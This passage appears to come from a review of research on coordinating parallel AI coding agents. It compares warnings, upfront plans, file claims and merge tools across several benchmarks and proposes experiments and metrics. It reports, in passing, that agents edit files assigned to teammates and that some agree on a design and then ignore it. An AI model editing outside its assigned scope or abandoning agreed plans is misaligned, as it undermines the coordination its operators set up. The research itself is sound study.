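A fairly cheap model handled the notices correctly in about 95% of runs, which suggests that the agents had mostly lacked information rather than the ability to use it. The experiment doesn't show how much the notices alone helped, because CoAgent also set a fixed order, filtered the reads and undid misplaced writes. Sending notices without a fixed order would have been a useful test.

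### A detailed plan against a vague warning

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) introduces NP-Bench, which compares no coordination with two remedies. One warns an agent when a teammate changes a file relevant to its work. The other makes a plan before work starts that divides the files among the agents and has changes to an interface merged before the code that uses it.

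| Successful runs | No coordination | Warning | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted scenarios | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In the scripted scenarios, warnings worked as well as the plan when one task followed another, but as badly as no coordination when the tasks overlapped. The simulated agent always changed its edit if a warning arrived in time or the plan required it, so these results show when information arrives, but not what a model would do with it.

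The live runs resemble the shop example. One agent renames an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, while another writes code that adds up invoices. The patches merge cleanly, but the total is wrong unless the second agent adapts its code.

The warning said only that a teammate might be editing the file. The plan described the exact change to the field and included an instruction to write for the new version, which would be merged first. The agent with the plan therefore had earlier and more detailed information, an assigned scope and a merge order. Muku acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences, and leaves testing a detailed but late warning to future work.

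The vague warning was unlikely to help, because the second agent worked in its own directory and couldn't look up the new name. Detail may explain most of the difference. Xia and colleagues rescued 82% of runs by giving blind agents accurate messages that didn't assign files or an order of work. But those messages also arrived in time, which may have contributed to the result.

Four sets of runs would separate the effect of a notice's timing from the effect of its detail. The agent would receive either a vague or a detailed notice, either before its first edit or after its last one. The files and merge order would stay the same. If detailed notices worked even when they came late, agents could repair their code afterwards, and earlier notice would mainly save them that work.

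Another of Muku's experiments varies only whether the agents have a record of which login module the team approved. The project has two interchangeable modules, and nothing in the code shows which one is approved. Without the record, the agents chose the wrong module in all five runs with each of two models. With it, they chose the right one every time. Ten wrong choices out of ten would be very unlikely if the agents were guessing at random, so they must have preferred that module. If the team had approved the module the agents preferred, the record might have seemed to make no difference.

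### Whether agents keep to their own files

A plan also fails if agents edit files that belong to other agents. None of the five agents that Muku checked did so, but with only five runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 45%. Muku also wrote the list of files for each task by hand, which avoids the hard part of planning.

In *Claim Plane*, a model predicted the agents' edits, and the strict version of the software made agents take turns whenever those edits might overlap. It matched the pass rate of serial work, 45 of 90 runs, but only by making agents take turns in 87 of the 90.

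A more flexible version allowed more parallel work and blocked any edit that the predictions didn't cover. It stopped 46 of 90 runs, and only 20 passed. In 45 of the 46 stopped runs, the model had predicted the right file but the wrong part of it.

Breaking a coordination rule isn't always harmful. The agents in *AgentRoom* claim files before editing them, but they can still edit files they haven't claimed. On average, 11% of the files changed in a run were unclaimed. Runs with such edits scored slightly higher than runs without them, 0.67 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of these edits fixed a teammate's mistake, and a strict lock would have blocked those fixes.

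### What automatic merging leaves unsolved

AgentRoom combines a CRDT with tools for claiming files and announcing progress. In its main experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 were asked to build a financial ledger. The same model then scored the code for coverage of the specification, signs of correctness, code quality and tests.

| Arrangement | Mean score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, separate copies combined at the end | 0.456 | 12 |
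| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents, shared files | 0.575 | 11 |
| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 7 |
| The same, with the coordination tools as well | 0.669 | 14 |

The conference abstract of *AgentRoom* states that removing the tools "loses most of the gain", but the full paper claims only that the averages came in this order. Adding the tools, the last step, raises the score by 0.081, or about one standard error, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

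The table also doesn't support the paper's conclusion that coordination matters more than shared files. Of the 0.213-point difference between separate copies and the full system, shared files account for 0.119 and everything else for 0.094. With Claude Haiku 4.5, two agents scored 0.657 with shared files alone and 0.662 with the full system. The separate copies were also a weak comparison. If both agents wrote a file with the same name, the program kept the later version and deleted the other, whereas Git would have reported a conflict instead of losing the update.

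*AgentRoom* has firmer evidence that pairs give up less often than single agents. Across four tasks and three models, single agents abandoned 40 of 131 runs, typically after writing one short file, while pairs abandoned 5 of 94. Much of this improvement could come from having a second worker rather than from preventing collisions. If each agent gave up independently 31% of the time, both members of a pair would give up in about 9% of runs.

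In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), agents coordinate only by watching the shared file. One agent writes an outline with gaps, and up to five others claim the gaps and fill them in. To claim a gap, an agent writes its name there, waits 50 milliseconds and checks that the name is still there. No merge failed in 600 runs, half of them parallel, on six small web applications. Depending on the application, parallel work was between 21% faster and 39% slower than sequential work. The three applications where parallel work was slower were also the ones where the parallel agents wrote 82% to 189% more code.

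Some merged programs still contained duplicate definitions or mismatched data types. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimates that 5–10% had such conflicts, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. An average of those two rates can't be lower than 20%, so the overall estimate is unreliable. Code from sequential runs also contained several type errors per thousand characters, and Pugachev gives no separate conflict rate for those runs, so the inspection doesn't show how many conflicts came from agents working in parallel.

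### Concurrency control or social skill

Yang and colleagues argue in their position paper that many failures blamed on poor communication are really concurrency problems, and that software should prevent them. *CooperBench* instead attributes agents' failures to a lack of social intelligence, meaning the ability to understand others, communicate and coordinate.

The same event can often be described either as a stale read, in database terms, or as poor communication. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent announces a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives.

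To support the concurrency account, Yang and colleagues cite Geng and Neubig's system of manager and engineer agents. The system scored 63.3% when the agents had separate worktrees and 55.5% when they shared one workspace, while a single agent scored 57.2%. Yang and colleagues also cite a system whose success rate fell from 22% to 10% when its developers removed the graph of dependencies between tasks. This second result is weaker evidence, because such a graph could help agents plan even if they never worked at the same time.

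They also argue that better models won't solve the problem, since conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows. That depends on how the models work. A model that rereads a file just before writing may shorten the time in which another agent can change the file unnoticed from minutes to seconds. However skilled the model is, removing that gap entirely requires an editing tool that checks the file and writes to it in a single step.

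The evidence for the social account comes from agents that could exchange messages but still failed. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents often discussed the right topics, such as the code they shared, but read messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Locks can't make agents follow a design they have agreed on.

But *CooperBench* also suggests that training contributes to the problem by teaching models to distrust claims they can't check, which makes it harder for agents on separate branches to work together. Some of its proposed remedies are technical, such as pasting function signatures into messages and testing the combined code before declaring it safe.

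An experiment could separate the two accounts by changing the agents' access to code and the quality of their messages independently.

| | Agents write their own messages | A coordinator writes accurate messages |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | Arrangement 1 | Arrangement 2 |
| Current shared code, with outdated writes rejected | Arrangement 3 | Arrangement 4 |

The coordinator would know both tasks, see both agents' work and describe each important change before the other agent relied on the old version. All four arrangements would have to use the same model, tasks, time limit and method of combining the code. CooperBench's teams changed several of these at once, so their better results can't settle the question.

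If arrangement 2 did much better than arrangement 1 and arrangement 3 didn't, the agents' main weakness would be communication. If only arrangement 3 did much better, the result would favour concurrency control. Both remedies might work, since an accurate message can replace access to the code, and the choice would then depend on cost. Any failures that remained in arrangement 4 would have another cause, such as ordinary coding mistakes or agents ignoring what they know.

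### Measures to report together

A coordination method can look good on one measure and poor on another. Uncoordinated agents were the fastest in the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, and Claim Plane's strict version was as reliable as serial work because it was almost entirely serial. Yang and colleagues ask benchmarks to report how often conflicts occur, how many the agents resolve, how much computation they waste and how much work really happens in parallel. A practical set of measures would be:

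| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Correctness relative to serial | The parallel pass rate divided by the pass rate for the same tasks one at a time |
| Speed | Serial time divided by parallel time, including merging and repairs |
| Tokens | The total for all agents, including planners and abandoned attempts, divided by the serial total |
| Lost work | Edits that disappeared without any agent having read them and decided to remove them |
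| Deadlocks and retries | The number per run, with the time and tokens each one wasted |

The average time per correct result combines correctness and speed. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, an uncoordinated run takes two thirds as long as a serial one but passes only 13% of the time. If serial runs always pass, repeating uncoordinated runs until one passes would take about 5.1 times as long, on average, as one serial run. With CoAgent, it would take about 0.75 times as long. These estimates assume that someone notices every failure and can start again from the original state, but restoring that state is often impossible on a live cluster.

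The measures also need to cover several levels of contention, the degree to which agents need the same state at the same time. In NP-Bench's scenario with unrelated tasks, all three arrangements succeeded, so that test alone would not have distinguished them. Results can also depend on the number of agents. On *AgentRoom*'s ledger task, the mean score fell from 0.669 with two agents to 0.553 with three and 0.489 with four. The four-agent score was lower than the score for one agent working alone.
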